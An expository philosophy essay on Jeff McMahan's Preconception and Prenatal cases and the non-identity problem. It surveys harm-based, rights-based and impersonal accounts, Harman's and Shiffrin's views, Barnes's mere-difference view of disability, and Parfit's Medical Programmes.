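# McMahan's Handicapped Child Case and Asymmetries in Causing People to Exist

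## Two ways a disabled child can come to be born

Philosophers who write about procreation often compare two ways in which a disabled child can come to be born. A woman may conceive a child who will be disabled when, by waiting or taking some precaution, she could have conceived a different, healthy child. Or someone may injure a fetus that would otherwise have grown into a healthy child. Most people think something has gone morally wrong in both cases, but only the injured child could have been healthy. The philosopher Jeff McMahan has used this contrast since the 1990s to ask what can be wrong with causing a badly off person to exist, and whether the fact that a person would have a good life is any reason to create them.

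*Wrongful Life* (McMahan 1997), a draft of a chapter published the next year, gives a mild version of the contrast. A woman has a temporary condition. If she conceives now, her child will have a slight cognitive deficit but will still be exceptionally bright, with an IQ of 160 against a population average of 100. If she waits a few months for the condition to clear, she will have a different child, without the deficit, whose IQ will be 170. Now suppose another woman, already pregnant, takes a drug that damages her fetus, so that her child has an IQ of 160 instead of 170. The outcomes look alike, since each woman has a child with an IQ of 160 when she could have had one with an IQ of 170. Neither child will have a hard life because of the deficit, so we can compare the cases without being swayed by pity. The pregnant woman's child lost ten points, but nobody did in the first case, because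 waiting would have produced a different child.

### The Negligent Physician

Most of the argument depends on cases that involve a much heavier loss. The shortened and revised text of *Wrongful Life* (McMahan 2001) opens with two of them, each about a doctor McMahan calls the Negligent Physician.

In the Preconception Case, a couple suspect that one of them carries a genetic defect that causes moderately severe cognitive impairment, and they ask for screening. The physician botches the test and assures them there is no risk. In fact the man is a carrier, and the woman conceives a child with the impairment. If the physician had done the test properly, a clinic would have isolated a single sperm from the man, corrected the defect, fertilized an egg with the sperm in vitro and placed the embryo in the woman's womb. She would then have had a child without the impairment.

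In the Prenatal Case, a physician carelessly prescribes a powerful drug to a woman in the eighth month of pregnancy. The drug damages the fetus's brain and leaves her child cognitively impaired.

Unlike the child in the other case, the disabled child in the Preconception Case would not have been healthy if the doctor had taken more care. The clinic would have picked one sperm out of a vast number, and the chance of its picking the same one is extremely small. McMahan also stipulates that the egg would have been different. The healthy child would therefore have grown from a different pair of gametes (the sperm and egg from which a person develops), and children who grow from different gametes of the same parents are siblings. So if the doctor had been careful, the disabled child would never have existed, and a brother or sister would have existed instead.

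If a woman who could conceive a disabled child now waits two months to conceive a healthy one, she will have a different child on either of the main views of identity, which Derek Parfit covered in *On Doing the Best for Our Children* (1976). On one view, known as the necessity of origin, the particular pair of cells from which a child grew is essential to his identity, so other cells would have produced another child. On the rival view, a child could have come from other cells, or even other parents, if the result had been sufficiently like him. But children conceived two months apart are as unlike as ordinary siblings, so they are different children on this view too. Parsons, in *Why the handicapped child case is hard*, likewise argues that the puzzle does not depend on the necessity of origin.

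In the Prenatal Case, McMahan assumes that by the eighth month the fetus is already someone the drug can injure. He compares the fetus with an infant whom somebody drops on its head. No one doubts that the brain-damaged child is the same child who would have grown up unimpaired. Likewise, the child impaired by the drug is the same one who would have lived without the impairment.

### "Worse for" and "bad for"

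An act is worse for someone when it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. In the Prenatal Case, the same child would have had a better life without the brain damage, so the physician's act was worse for the child. In the Preconception Case, there is no other possible life of the same child to compare. Saying that the botched screening was worse for the child implies that good screening would have been better for the child, but with good screening that child would never have existed.

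Similar reasoning seems to show that death is never worse for the person who dies, which might cast doubt on the argument. McMahan replies that in the case of death, we can compare a longer life with a shorter one and ask which is better to have. We can't make that comparison when the alternative is never existing, because there is only one life.

An act might affect a child's life in another way that wrongs the child. In *Asymmetries in the Morality of Causing People to Exist*, McMahan (2009) distinguishes what is worse for a person from what is bad for them. A life is worth living when the good in it for the person outweighs the bad, and miserable when the bad outweighs the good. Causing a miserable person to exist is bad for that person because the life is bad in itself, but it is not worse for them than never existing. McMahan calls this a noncomparative harm. Causing someone to exist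 whose life is worth living is a noncomparative benefit, because it is good for that person, though not better for them than never existing.

The distinction does not help in the Preconception Case, because McMahan assumes that the child's life, though drastically limited in the goods it can contain, is worth living. The physician's act was therefore not worse for the child, and on the whole it does not seem to have been bad for the child either. It may even have been good. Most people still think that the physician did wrong, and for reasons that go beyond the burden on the parents. Parfit calls this difficulty the non-identity problem, the problem of explaining what is wrong with an act that produces a badly off person whose life is worth living and who would never have existed without it.

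The assumption that the child's life is worth living matters. In "wrongful life" suits, a disabled child claims damages for having come into existence, typically on the grounds that the child's life is not worth living. The moral objection to causing such a life is easy to state. McMahan also applies the term to lives that are worth living, where the objection is harder to state.

The problem also arises outside clinics. Parfit remarked that even a fuel crisis changes the timing of many conceptions. He imagined a society choosing a policy that slightly raises the quality of life for about three generations and greatly lowers it for several later ones. Over time the policy also changes who meets, who marries and when they conceive. The people who live in the bad later period would not have existed under the more prudent policy, so the choice was not worse for any of them. *The Nonidentity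 Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of climate policy, where strong action now would probably not make any particular future person better off, since it would change which people will exist.

### Three kinds of choice

McMahan (2005), in *Causing Disabled People to Exist and Causing People to Be Disabled*, distinguishes different-child choices from child-or-no-child choices. A different-child choice determines which possible child will exist. The woman who can conceive now or wait makes this kind of choice, as do parents who create several embryos in vitro, test them and implant one without the defect. A child-or-no-child choice determines whether a child will exist at all, as when a couple learn of a genetic risk and decide against having children.

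McMahan uses "same-child choice" narrowly, for the choice between letting a disabled individual live and killing it near the beginning of its life. The name applies equally well to a wider class, every choice that affects how well the same child fares. This class includes the choice in the Prenatal Case and the pregnant woman's choice about the drug in the IQ pair.

An observer can't always tell which kind of choice someone faces, because the answer can depend on when people like us begin to exist. Suppose a woman ends a pregnancy after a test finds a defect. If one of us already exists in her womb and she has no further children, she faces a same-child choice even in McMahan's narrow sense. If no one exists there yet, she faces a child-or-no-child choice, unless she then conceives a healthy child whom she would not otherwise have had. In that case, ending the pregnancy and conceiving again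 together amount to a different-child choice.

### When a person begins to exist

McMahan holds that each of us begins to exist when the fetus's brain acquires the capacity for consciousness. He puts this between the 20th and 28th weeks of gestation in the 2001 text, and between 22 and 30 weeks after conception in the 2005 article. (If thirty weeks seems too close to the eighth month, the drug in the Prenatal Case can be taken in the ninth without changing the argument.) Before that point, on his view, there is a living human organism but none of us yet exists, because we are essentially minds, not organisms. Other philosophers draw the line at conception, at the point when an embryo can no longer split into twins, or at the first significant activity in the fetal brain.

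If McMahan is right, some damage during pregnancy determines which child will exist rather than injuring a child. The 1997 draft illustrates this with a variant in which a physician prescribes a drug without checking whether his patient is pregnant or warning her that it causes serious birth defects. The patient is in early pregnancy but does not discover this until she has finished the course and moved to another area. She does not know the drug's effects, so she does not mention it to her new doctor. Seven months later she gives birth to a child with moderately severe cognitive impairment. Most people would say that this child would have been healthy but for the drug. McMahan suspects they say so partly because they picture the child as already present in the embryo. If no one was present yet, the drug altered the conditions under which someone came to exist, and McMahan says it is "not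 absurd" to think that the healthy child would have been someone else.

A further variant applies the same idea before conception. The clinic has already extracted one sperm and one egg when the couple ask for screening, so the gametes will be the same whether or not the physician does his job. A competent physician would have had the sperm altered before fertilisation. McMahan thinks it defensible that the altered sperm would have led to a different person, most plausibly because a different mind would have emerged in the same organism. The necessity of origin, the doctrine that a person could not have come from other gametes, leaves open whether the same gametes, after a large enough change, could have given rise to someone else.

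Suppose that something damages a fetal brain just before a particular person would begin to exist, badly enough to cause moderately severe impairment. On McMahan's view, the damage prevents that person from ever existing, and a different, disabled person comes to exist instead. If the same damage occurs just after the person begins to exist, that person suffers it. A small difference in timing therefore determines whether the damage has a victim, which McMahan admits seems strange.

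His reply draws on reductionism about personal identity, the view that being the same person over time consists wholly in physical continuity, psychological continuity or both. Facts about continuity may sometimes not settle whether someone is the same person. McMahan extends the idea from identity over time to identity across possible histories. Near t, on either side, there may be no truth, not even an unknowable one, about whether the impaired child would have been the same individual.

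This makes the boundary less sharp, but it creates a problem. If it is indeterminate whether the unimpaired child would have been this child, then it is also indeterminate whether the damage was worse for this child, and any complaint that depends on that comparison is indeterminate too. McMahan also gives little argument for the step from times to possible histories, though he finds it plausible.

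Whether a change to an embryo affects who comes to exist depends on more than its timing. A change that gave the person blue eyes instead of brown would surely result in the same person, and McMahan thinks he would still have existed if his embryo had failed to develop a left hand. He is less sure about a change of sex. He says he has no criterion, but suggests as a rough guide that a change is more likely to determine who exists if it happens before the person exists, if it greatly affects how the brain develops, or if it is physically radical without affecting the brain. He does not say how far along the pregnancy is in the IQ pair. Even if the woman took the drug early, a loss of ten points from 170 looks small enough that the same child would exist, though nobody can be certain without a criterion.

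McMahan's view has an awkward consequence for disability politics. Critics of genetic screening object that it prevents disabled people from existing. They can consistently welcome cures, which help a disabled person without replacing anyone. But on McMahan's view, a radical gene therapy early in pregnancy might not cure anyone. In that case it would, like screening, prevent one child from existing and cause another to exist.

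McMahan does not need to settle the contested variants. The 2001 text leaves them out and keeps the two clear cases.

### Where the cases come from

The wait-or-conceive structure comes from Parfit. His 1976 paper contains both halves of the comparison. One woman could wait two months before conceiving, while another plans to become pregnant in a few months and needs treatment now to prevent her child from being disabled. Parfit assumes that the treatment would not change which child she has, but concedes in a note that "we could hardly know" this. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he expanded the pair into a choice between two national testing programmes, which McMahan discusses at length. Parfit still used the structure in his last paper on the subject, *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem*, where a woman named Clare must choose between conceiving a child now who would live to forty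 and waiting two months to conceive a different child who would live to eighty.

"The handicapped child case" is a label for this family of examples. Parsons uses it for a variant of Parfit's problem, but McMahan gives his own cases other names. McMahan does use the word in the 1997 draft, though not to name a case. He writes of "handicapped children" when he discusses Parfit's testing programmes, and elsewhere of a child who is "caused to exist with a handicap".

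The woman who could wait and the injured fetus are also absent from the 2009 chapter on asymmetries, though readers may associate it with these cases. The chapter cites "Wrongful Life" only in two notes. It discusses a question the cases lead to, which is whether there is a moral reason to create people whose lives would be good, as there is a reason not to create people whose lives would be miserable.

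## Whether the disabled child has been harmed

The botched screening in the Preconception Case was not worse for the child, though most people's first thought is that the physician harmed the child. That thought is mistaken only if harming someone requires leaving them worse off, and several philosophers deny that it does. Gardner (2014) calls any attempt to solve the non-identity problem by dropping that condition a harm-based approach. Gardner requires such an approach only to identify a moral reason against the act that has something to do with the child's own well-being, and to explain how strong that reason is. It need not show that the act was wrong all things considered.

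### A "harmed condition"

McMahan begins with a case that suits the approach, in which a physician gives a badly tested fertility drug to a woman who has trouble conceiving. The drug allows her to conceive, but it also gives her child a dreadful disease later in life. It seems reasonable to say that the physician harmed the child by causing the disease, even though the child would never have existed without the drug. Matthew Hanser defended this line of thought in 1990. He argued that being morally accountable for another person's suffering a harm is enough to explain why the action is objectionable.

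The impairment in the Preconception Case was part of the child's nature from the start, unlike a disease, which happens to a child. To cover such an impairment, McMahan borrows Joel Feinberg's notion of a "harmed condition", a condition that damages a person's whole network of interests and results from an earlier act of harming. One can then object that the physician caused a child to exist in a harmed condition. But Feinberg himself thought that the agent in such a case introduces an evil into the world without harming anyone. Steinbock and McClamrock (1994), in *When is Birth Unfair to the Child?*, likewise conclude that wrongful life claims can rarely meet Feinberg's conditions for harm, and they appeal to a principle of parental responsibility instead.

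It is also hard to say which conditions count as harmful. If plain looks or low intelligence do, people who can predict that their children will be plain or slow harm those children by having them. McMahan adds that everyone has some inborn trait that frustrates their interests, and gives the example of his own frustrated interest in achieving great things in philosophy. A threshold of severity would exclude such cases. But suppose a couple ask for screening for a defect that lowers a child's IQ by about 60 points. The physician botches the test, and they have a child with an IQ of 90 instead of a different child with an IQ of 150. We would criticize this physician on much the same grounds as the original one. But an IQ of 90 is only ordinary low intelligence and does not meet the threshold, so on the harm-based approach the only objection is to the effect on the couple.

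Causation might separate the cases. Parents of a plain child cause the child to exist, but no act of theirs makes the child plain, while the fertility drug does cause the disease. McMahan answers that the botched screening is like the parents' act and unlike the drug, because it led to this child's existence and the impairment is just the way this child is. Hanser's 1990 account runs into the same difficulty. He held that a woman who conceives during a temporary condition is not responsible for the circumstances that produce the defect, and he set wrongful procreation aside as a special problem. Harman (2004), in *Can We Harm and Benefit in Creating?*, replies that a factor we are not responsible for can still give us a reason not to act, if our act and that factor would together produce a bad result. In *Harming and Procreating*, Hanser later returned to whether an account that works for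 radiation victims can also show that parents harm a disabled child they conceive.

### The goods of the child's life

Even if the impairment is a harm that the physician caused, the good in the child's life outweighs the impairment and its effects. We accept that surgeons cut and disfigure people to save their lives, because the patients gain more than they lose. If the physician's act is different, consent can't explain why, since surgeons may also operate on unconscious patients. Nor can the difference be that the physician is responsible for the impairment but not for the good things in the child's life. If he is responsible for the bad features of the child's nature, he is equally responsible for the good ones.

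McMahan thinks that refusing to count these goods makes having a child always worse than not having one, other things being equal. Any child might have a congenital harmed condition. If the goods of a life can't make up for such a condition when it occurs, it is hard to see how the likelihood of those goods could make up for the risk of it. Even a small risk would then count against having a child, with no goods to offset it. The parents' interest in having a child might outweigh a small risk, but ordinary procreation would then need that interest to excuse it. McMahan finds this hard to believe and treats it as decisive against the approach.

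### Rights and condition X

Appealing to rights seems to solve this problem, because an act can violate someone's rights even if it is done for their own good and benefits them on balance. The goods of the child's life would therefore not excuse the physician. James Woodward defended an account of this kind in 1986. He held that people have rights against policies that others know will kill, injure or poison them, at least when there is no weighty justification and a safer policy is available.

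McMahan tests the rights-based approach with an imaginary disability, condition X. Life with condition X is worth living, but the condition is serious enough that, on this approach, causing someone to exist with it violates that person's rights. Suppose a fetus late in pregnancy has a fatal disease, and the only treatment will save it but leave it with condition X. Treating it seems clearly permissible. Yet the treatment apparently violates a right, and the approach was designed to rule out the benefit to the fetus as an excuse.

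A defender can reply that the fetus also has a right to be saved, which takes priority because life matters more than freedom from condition X. McMahan doubts that the importance of the interests at stake settles which right takes priority. A person's interest in staying alive supports a right against being killed as well as a right to be saved, yet most theorists of rights think the first is much stronger because it is a right against interference rather than a right to help. By the same reasoning, the right not to be disabled may be stronger than the right to be saved.

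Even if the right to be saved outweighs the right not to be given condition X, the problem returns for treatment early in pregnancy. On McMahan's view, nobody exists yet who could have a right to be saved. But if the doctor treats the early fetus, a person will later exist who has a right not to have been given condition X. The rights-based approach then permits the treatment late in pregnancy and forbids it early on, which seems backwards, or at least arbitrary. Someone who thinks we begin to exist at conception can avoid this result, but only by granting early fetuses a right to be saved, which has large implications for abortion.

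The early case depends on McMahan's contested view of when we begin to exist, unlike the late case and the version in his *Preventing the Existence of People with Disabilities* (2005), where the patient is an infant. He adds there that most disabled people would probably be indignant to hear that allowing them to exist had violated their rights.

Woodward could answer that no one has a right against the treatment that causes condition X, just as he denies that anyone has a right against an amputation needed to save their life. But Harman asks why people would lack a right against the amputation and yet have one against being poisoned by nuclear waste, when they could not have existed without the policy that produced the waste. Woodward seems to posit rights wherever they give the correct verdict, without explaining why people have rights in those cases and not in others.

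### The couple with no alternative

Both approaches find the objection in the child's own condition. To test whether that condition is objectionable by itself, McMahan imagines a couple who can only choose between having a child with the disability and having no child. Most people, he says, think it would not be wrong for them to have a child, provided that the child's life would be worth living and their motives were decent. But their child's condition could be exactly the same as that of the child in the Preconception Case. If the condition alone made the physician's act objectionable, it should make theirs objectionable too. McMahan suspects the difference is that the couple in the Preconception Case could have had a healthy child instead.

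McMahan considers one victim-based account that might distinguish the two cases. Gregory Kavka had used "restricted life" for a life seriously deficient in something that generally makes human lives valuable, though typically still worth living. McMahan uses the term for a life that the person enjoys but that is objectively not worth living. His example is Hitler, who seems to have been satisfied with a life that was dreadful even for him. A restricted life in this sense would be bad for the child, but not as bad as a life of misery, so a couple's wish for a child might justify having the child if they had no alternative, but not if they could have a healthy child instead. The account fits both verdicts, but it describes hardly any lives. Nobody can predict before conception that a child will become a tyrant who is satisfied with his life. Severe cognitive impairment is a likelier candidate,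 but we do not think that animals with similar capacities have lives not worth living.

### Shiffrin and Harman

Two later defences of noncomparative harm challenge McMahan's argument from surgery. One is Seana Shiffrin's, published in 1999. An MIT OpenCourseWare handout on her paper introduces the issue through Jimmy, who could not have been born without his painful, untreatable condition. Shiffrin argues that we may injure someone without their consent to spare them a greater harm, as when a rescuer breaks an unconscious person's arm to save their life, but not merely to give them a benefit they could do without. In her best-known example, a rich man drops gold cubes from a plane as gifts to the already well-off people of a neighbouring island. One cube breaks a man's arm, and he has a complaint even if he is better off overall.

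Surgery is a poor model for procreation because the surgeon saves the patient from something worse. The physician did not save the child from a harm, since never existing is not a harm. The gold example is also an imperfect model. The injured man could have had the gold without the injury if the cube had landed a yard away, but the child in the Preconception Case could not have had its life without the impairment.

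Shiffrin's argument also applies to every birth, since all lives contain serious harms and nobody consents to being born. She accepts that ordinary procreation is more morally troubling than people suppose, though she doesn't call it always wrong. Others have taken her reasoning further, and their argument against procreation differs from David Benatar's better-known one. Someone who shares McMahan's confidence that there is no presumption against having children will see the argument's application to every birth as a reason to reject Shiffrin's principle.

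Harman (2009), in *Harming as Causing Harm*, tries to show that the objection does not apply to ordinary procreation. On her view, an act harms someone if it causes them pain, disease, disability, early death or some other state that is bad in itself. She suggests counting a state as bad if it is worse in some way than the normal healthy state of the person's species. She also holds that an act causes whatever would not have happened without it, so the physician does cause the impairment. Surgeons also harm their patients on this view, but permissibly, because they prevent a greater harm.

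On Harman's account, greater benefits alone do not justify a harm. Benefits give no reason to act rather than refrain if the person would not exist without the act and refraining would have provided similar benefits to someone. A woman who conceives a blind child now gives that child a life full of good things, but if she waits, she will give another child the same sort of life without the blindness. The only relevant difference between her options is therefore the harm, which counts against conceiving now. By the same reasoning, the botched screening is wrong.

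When the alternative is no child, the benefits may justify the harm if they are large enough and the harm is not too severe. Harman thinks that they do in ordinary procreation, even without counting the parents' interests. McMahan's couple may therefore be doing nothing wrong, depending on how serious the disability is. Harman also disputes how much agreement there is about such couples. She says that people's intuitions differ about a woman whose every child would be deaf, and about an enslaved couple in the American South in 1800 whose child would be a slave.

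Harman's account also covers some choices that change how many people will exist, such as adopting a lax policy on nuclear waste when nobody can predict whether it will lead to more people or fewer. She says we should give each possibility a probability of about one half. If the policy led to fewer people, adopting it would be wrong for the same reason as conceiving the blind child, since refraining would provide at least as many people with similar benefits. She thinks an even chance of acting wrongly is enough to require caution.

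This answer is better than McMahan's argument allows for, but it has two gaps. First, the child with an IQ of 90 is not below any normal healthy standard, so Harman's suggested baseline does not explain what was wrong with that physician's carelessness. Second, a species baseline is itself questionable. In *Benefit, Disability and the Non-Identity Problem*, Lillehammer describes Eric, a happy pet dog who hunts badly, catches diseases easily and would do poorly in the wild. He argues that what matters is whether Eric can live well in the home he will actually have. Lillehammer is criticizing the idea that breeders must produce the greatest possible benefit, but his point also counts against measuring a creature's condition by a standard that ignores its surroundings.

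The other gap is more serious. Harman's account sets aside the benefits to the disabled child because somebody else would have received similar ones. That is no answer from the child's point of view, since a sibling's good life would have been of no use to him. The account relies on a comparison between different possible children to get the Preconception Case right, and McMahan said this was what the victim-based approaches were missing. Harman has shown that there can be a reason against the act that concerns the child, but not that this reason on its own explains why the act was wrong.

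The wider debate about harm is also unsettled. Eggleston, in *Some Acts Really Harm*, defends the standard account against Alastair Norcross, who thinks that whether an act harms depends on the alternative we compare it with. *What it means for an event to harm* (2024) defends a version of the increasingly popular view that an event harms someone if it causes them to be worse off, measured against a historical baseline. A baseline in the person's own past is little help in the Preconception Case, because the child had no past before the impairment.

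### Whether disability makes a life worse

Everything so far assumes that disability tends to make a life worse, which many disabled people reject. McMahan quotes Harriet McBryde Johnson, a disabled lawyer, who objected to the "unexamined assumption" that disabled people are inherently worse off. If she is right, the disabled child is not in a harmed condition, and it is unclear what is wrong even in the Prenatal Case.

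In his other 2005 paper, McMahan claims only that some disabilities make it likely that a life will go less well. Probably no merely physical disability makes this inevitable, and some disabled people have conspicuously better lives than most people without disabilities.

McMahan's argument against the critics begins with people who oppose screening for disability. In a case he calls the Aphrodisiac, a woman takes a drug that increases her pleasure during sex. The drug also destroys the egg she has just released, makes her ovaries release another and damages the new egg, so she conceives a disabled child instead of a healthy one. She wants a child and knows the likely effect, but takes the drug anyway, mainly for the pleasure. Most of us think she acts wrongly, even though the child's life is worth living and taking the drug was not worse for that child.

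According to McMahan, opponents of screening can't consistently agree that it is wrong to cause a disabled child to exist instead of a healthy one. They think that people must not try to avoid this outcome, and that the state may take away the means of trying. He asks how it can be wrong to cause an outcome that people must allow, if the means are otherwise permissible. It doesn't help to say that causing a disability is worse than allowing one, because these opponents think that allowing it is required.

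The argument works best against people who oppose screening because of its results, such as a smaller and politically weaker disabled community, since taking the drug would have the opposite results. Others object to the insulting message that screening sends, and they might say that causing disability can be wrong even if screening is a wrong way to prevent it. McMahan replies that publicly condemning the woman, or banning the drug because it causes birth defects, would send much the same message.

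Some critics may accept that the woman does nothing wrong, since her act is worse for nobody. McMahan therefore turns to injuries to a fetus that is already the same individual as the later child. Those who think disability is neutral usually explain the wrong of disabling an adult by the burdens of the transition, such as pain, a long adjustment and the loss of projects that shaped the person's life. They can add that it violates the person's autonomy and bodily integrity. But a child disabled before birth has no earlier projects to give up, and a fetus has no autonomy to violate. McMahan agrees that an injury to a fetus can violate the later person's right to bodily integrity, but only if that person has reason to object, as they would if the injury harmed them. He concludes that if disability is not bad for them, the critics have no remaining objection to the injury, unless they hold that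 a fetus is already a person with a right to bodily integrity.

McMahan admits that some defenders of deaf parents would let a couple alter a fetus's hearing to make their child deaf. But nearly all of them deny that deafness is a disability, and he doubts they would say the same about missing limbs or severe cognitive impairment.

McMahan dismisses one other explanation too quickly. A child injured before birth may suffer from discrimination, but he says that the discrimination, not the disability, would then be to blame for the child's unhappiness. That may be true, but the risk of discrimination is still a reason not to injure the child. This reason would disappear in a society that treated disabled people fairly, however, and injuring a fetus would presumably still seem wrong there.

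### Barnes's answer

Elizabeth Barnes defends what she calls the mere-difference view, on which disability makes people different but does not by itself make them worse off. *What Is the Bad-Difference View of Disability?* lists McMahan's article among the works that hold the rival bad-difference view. In *Reply to Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu*, Barnes (2016) answers critics who had made an argument much like McMahan's. One of their examples was a pregnant woman who takes thalidomide for morning sickness. Barnes agrees that this is wrong, but points out that about 40 per cent of the infants born with the drug's effects died within a year, so the example does not isolate disability. The critics' other example, a drug that makes a child deaf and blind, is harder to set aside.

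Barnes says that the mere-difference view can condemn such acts without treating disability as bad. She argues that it would be wrong to try to turn an intersex child into a female one, even if neither condition is worse than the other. This challenges McMahan's step about bodily integrity, since a person may have reason to object to a change that did not leave them worse off. Barnes also denies that one reason must cover every case. Becoming disabled can be a serious harm even if being disabled is not, and consent, stigma and the relation between parent and child matter differently in different cases. She thinks that it is sometimes acceptable for parents to knowingly conceive a disabled child, but wrong when they do it frivolously or carelessly. That seems to cover the woman who takes the aphrodisiac. But it is hard to see why pleasure is too frivolous a reason if it makes no important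 difference which child she has, unless the explanation is again the prejudice that the disabled child will face.

The ban on interference may also rule out cures, because if disabling a fetus is wrong on the grounds that it changes the child so deeply, curing one may be wrong for the same reason. Barnes sees a symmetry between causing and removing disability, though she says that other defenders of the mere-difference view need not accept it, and that the two need not be equally wrong. Fritz (2022), in *Removing Disability in Children*, replies that the right standard for children is protecting their interests, not non-interference, which makes it at least permissible for parents to remove a disability. But whether a cure serves the child's interests depends partly on whether the disability is bad for the child, which is the original dispute. *Why Inflicting Disability is Wrong* agrees with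 Barnes that inflicting disability is wrong, but argues that in a number of cases neither transition costs nor non-interference explains why.

The two sides also rely on different evidence. Barnes points to what disabled people say about their own lives. People without disabilities predict disabled people's well-being badly, and societies have often made serious mistakes by dismissing what marginalized groups say about themselves, as with gay people in the 1950s. She accepts that this testimony can be wrong, but thinks it takes very good reasons to override it. McMahan asks us to imagine someone with every disability at once, whose life would surely be worse than most even in a fair society. He argues that if each disability were neutral, the combination should be neutral too. Blindness may seem neutral because hearing can compensate for it, but someone who is also deaf can't compensate that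 way.

That shows that each disability takes something away, but not that a single disability makes a life worse overall, because McMahan's own explanation allows that a person's other abilities may compensate for it. Barnes can accept the loss. She says her limited mobility would put her at a disadvantage in running and lifting in any society, but denies that having fewer options always means having a worse life. Similarly, nobody assumes that Michael Phelps has a better life than the rest of us because he can swim faster.

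McMahan and Barnes may disagree less about physical disability than the labels for their views suggest. But the Preconception Case involves cognitive impairment, to which Barnes's explanations apply less well. She says that making someone severely cognitively disabled would take away much that they value, interrupt their projects and alter their personality, and might replace one person with another. None of this applies to a child who has been impaired from the start. McMahan believes that certain psychological capacities are good in themselves for whoever has them. This would explain why their absence is a loss even to someone who never had them, but he does not defend the belief in the article.

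## Whether injuring a fetus is worse than conceiving a worse-off child

To account for the botched screening, Harman has to compare the disabled child with the healthy child who could have existed instead. If that comparison explains why the physician's act was wrong, the Prenatal Case seems to involve something more, because there the physician also made an actual child worse off. Parfit thought this makes no moral difference.

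### The Medical Programmes

His argument uses two rare conditions that only special tests can detect. If a pregnant woman has Condition J, her child will have a certain disability unless she gets a simple treatment. If a woman conceives while she has Condition K, her child will have the same disability. Doctors can't treat Condition K, but it always disappears within two months.

Health planners have designed two programmes and can afford only one. Pregnancy Testing would test millions of pregnant women and treat those with Condition J. Preconception Testing would test millions of women who intend to become pregnant and warn those with Condition K to wait at least two months. With Pregnancy Testing, 1,000 children a year would be born healthy instead of disabled, while with Preconception Testing, 1,000 healthy children a year would be born instead of 1,000 different, disabled children.

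Cancelling Pregnancy Testing would therefore be worse for 1,000 children a year, while cancelling Preconception Testing would be worse for none of the disabled children, since they would not have existed if the programme had been kept. The parents would fare the same in either case. Parfit judged the programmes equally worthwhile, and said that if Preconception Testing would detect more cases, the planners should keep that one. These judgements reflect his No-Difference View, on which a bad effect is equally objectionable whether or not it is worse for any particular person. As McMahan observes, the planners injure nobody and are not negligent, so we can compare the two results without also judging a careless doctor.

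In 1986, Parfit wrote of a pair of acts similar to cancelling the two programmes that if the objections to them are equally strong, this suggests that they are the same objection. The objection to cancelling Preconception Testing can't be that this is worse for the disabled children. If the same objection applies to cancelling Pregnancy Testing, then the fact that this is worse for the children doesn't even partly explain the objection. Parfit extended this conclusion to all of beneficence, the part of morality concerned with people's well-being. He thought its reasons are all fundamentally impersonal.

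In "Wrongful Life", McMahan assumes for the sake of argument that the objections are equally strong, but denies that they are the same. Parfit's inference from equal strength to sameness looks weak. Breaking a promise and carelessly injuring someone may be equally serious, but they are wrong for different reasons.

### The Impersonal Comparative Principle

Parfit gives an impersonal objection for choices in which the same number of people would ever live whatever we do. In these choices, he claims, an outcome is worse if the people who live are worse off than those who would otherwise have lived. McMahan calls this the Impersonal Comparative Principle.

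The principle clarifies a claim made by both Joel Feinberg and the philosopher John Harris, that the wrong in such cases lies in bringing unnecessary suffering into the world. All human suffering is unnecessary in the sense that people could stop having children. But a disabled child could not have the good things in their life without the suffering in it. That suffering is unnecessary only because a different child could have had at least as many good things with less suffering, which is the comparison in the principle.

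The principle also fits the two verdicts that are hard to explain on victim-based accounts. The botched screening led to a worse outcome because a better-off child could have existed instead. The couple who can have only a disabled child are choosing between having a disabled child and having none. The principle does not apply to such choices, so it gives no reason to object to their having a child.

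McMahan raises two main objections. The first, which he takes from Robert Adams, concerns animals. Parfit's wording mentions only people, but McMahan sees no obvious reason for the restriction. If the principle covers animals too, someone who could either have a child or breed a dog would bring about the worse outcome by breeding the dog, and breeding a lizard would be worse still. A defender might say that the principle only ranks outcomes, but then some further principle has to explain why the physician acted wrongly, and it would presumably imply that the dog breeder did too. The best reply is to limit the principle to comparisons between lives of the same kind. McMahan doubts that there is a good rationale for this limit but does not rule one out. In any case, the Medical Programmes compare children with children, so the objection does little to show that Parfit was wrong about them.

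The other objection, which concerns compensation, is stronger. Suppose the physician in the Preconception Case should have accepted a certain cost, if necessary, to make sure the couple conceived a healthy child. It seems natural that he should now spend at least that much to improve the disabled child's life. But suppose the money would help this child only a little, while it would raise another child who is just as badly off to the level the healthy child would have enjoyed. If the physician's only reason is to repair an impersonally worse outcome, he should give the money to the other child.

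We could perhaps accept this in the Preconception Case. McMahan is unsure whether the physician in that case owes the child anything, or whether the child only has the same claim on society as anyone else who is badly off through no fault of their own. In the Prenatal Case, though, almost everyone believes that the physician owes compensation to the child whose brain he damaged. If the objection to his act is the same impersonal one, he has no more reason to compensate this child than the physician in the Preconception Case has to compensate the child in that case.

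Parfit could reply that compensation belongs to the morality of rights, which he excluded from his claims about beneficence. This would preserve the injured child's claim to compensation, but there would then be an objection to the physician's act in the Prenatal Case that doesn't apply in the Preconception Case. Parfit would therefore have to give up the view McMahan set out to refute, that the two physicians' acts are objectionable for exactly the same reason.

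### The Encompassing Account

McMahan's alternative, the Encompassing Account, includes both person-affecting and impersonal reasons. When an effect is worse for someone, the only reasons to prevent it are person-affecting, even if the outcome is also impersonally worse. When an effect is worse for nobody, the reasons to prevent it are impersonal. A person-affecting reason is always at least as strong as the impersonal reason would have been, and sometimes much stronger.

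On the Encompassing Account, impersonal and person-affecting reasons do not combine. If they did, injuring a fetus would always be worse than conceiving an equally disabled child, because there would be an impersonal objection to both acts and a person-affecting objection only to the injury. Instead, the two acts can be equally bad for different reasons. McMahan doesn't say why the impersonal reason should stop counting once there is a victim. One possible explanation is that combining the reasons would count the same loss twice.

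The account allows us to agree with Parfit about the Medical Programmes, but does not require us to. McMahan imagines how someone might reason from the children's points of view. If the planners cancel Pregnancy Testing, each disabled child can truly think, "It could have been better for me." If they cancel Preconception Testing, each disabled child can think only that a better-off person might have existed instead, which nearly all of us could think about ourselves. This reasoning requires only that the first group, unlike the second, could truthfully say that they had lost something. The children need not actually have these thoughts or suffer from them.

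The same contrast applies to the two women whose children have an IQ of 160, since only the child whose mother took the drug could have had an IQ of 170. McMahan says it is "not absurd" to think that the drug's effect is worse, but he says the difference can only be very slight. This seems about right, since the injured child has lost something, but losing ten points from an IQ of 170 is a small loss.

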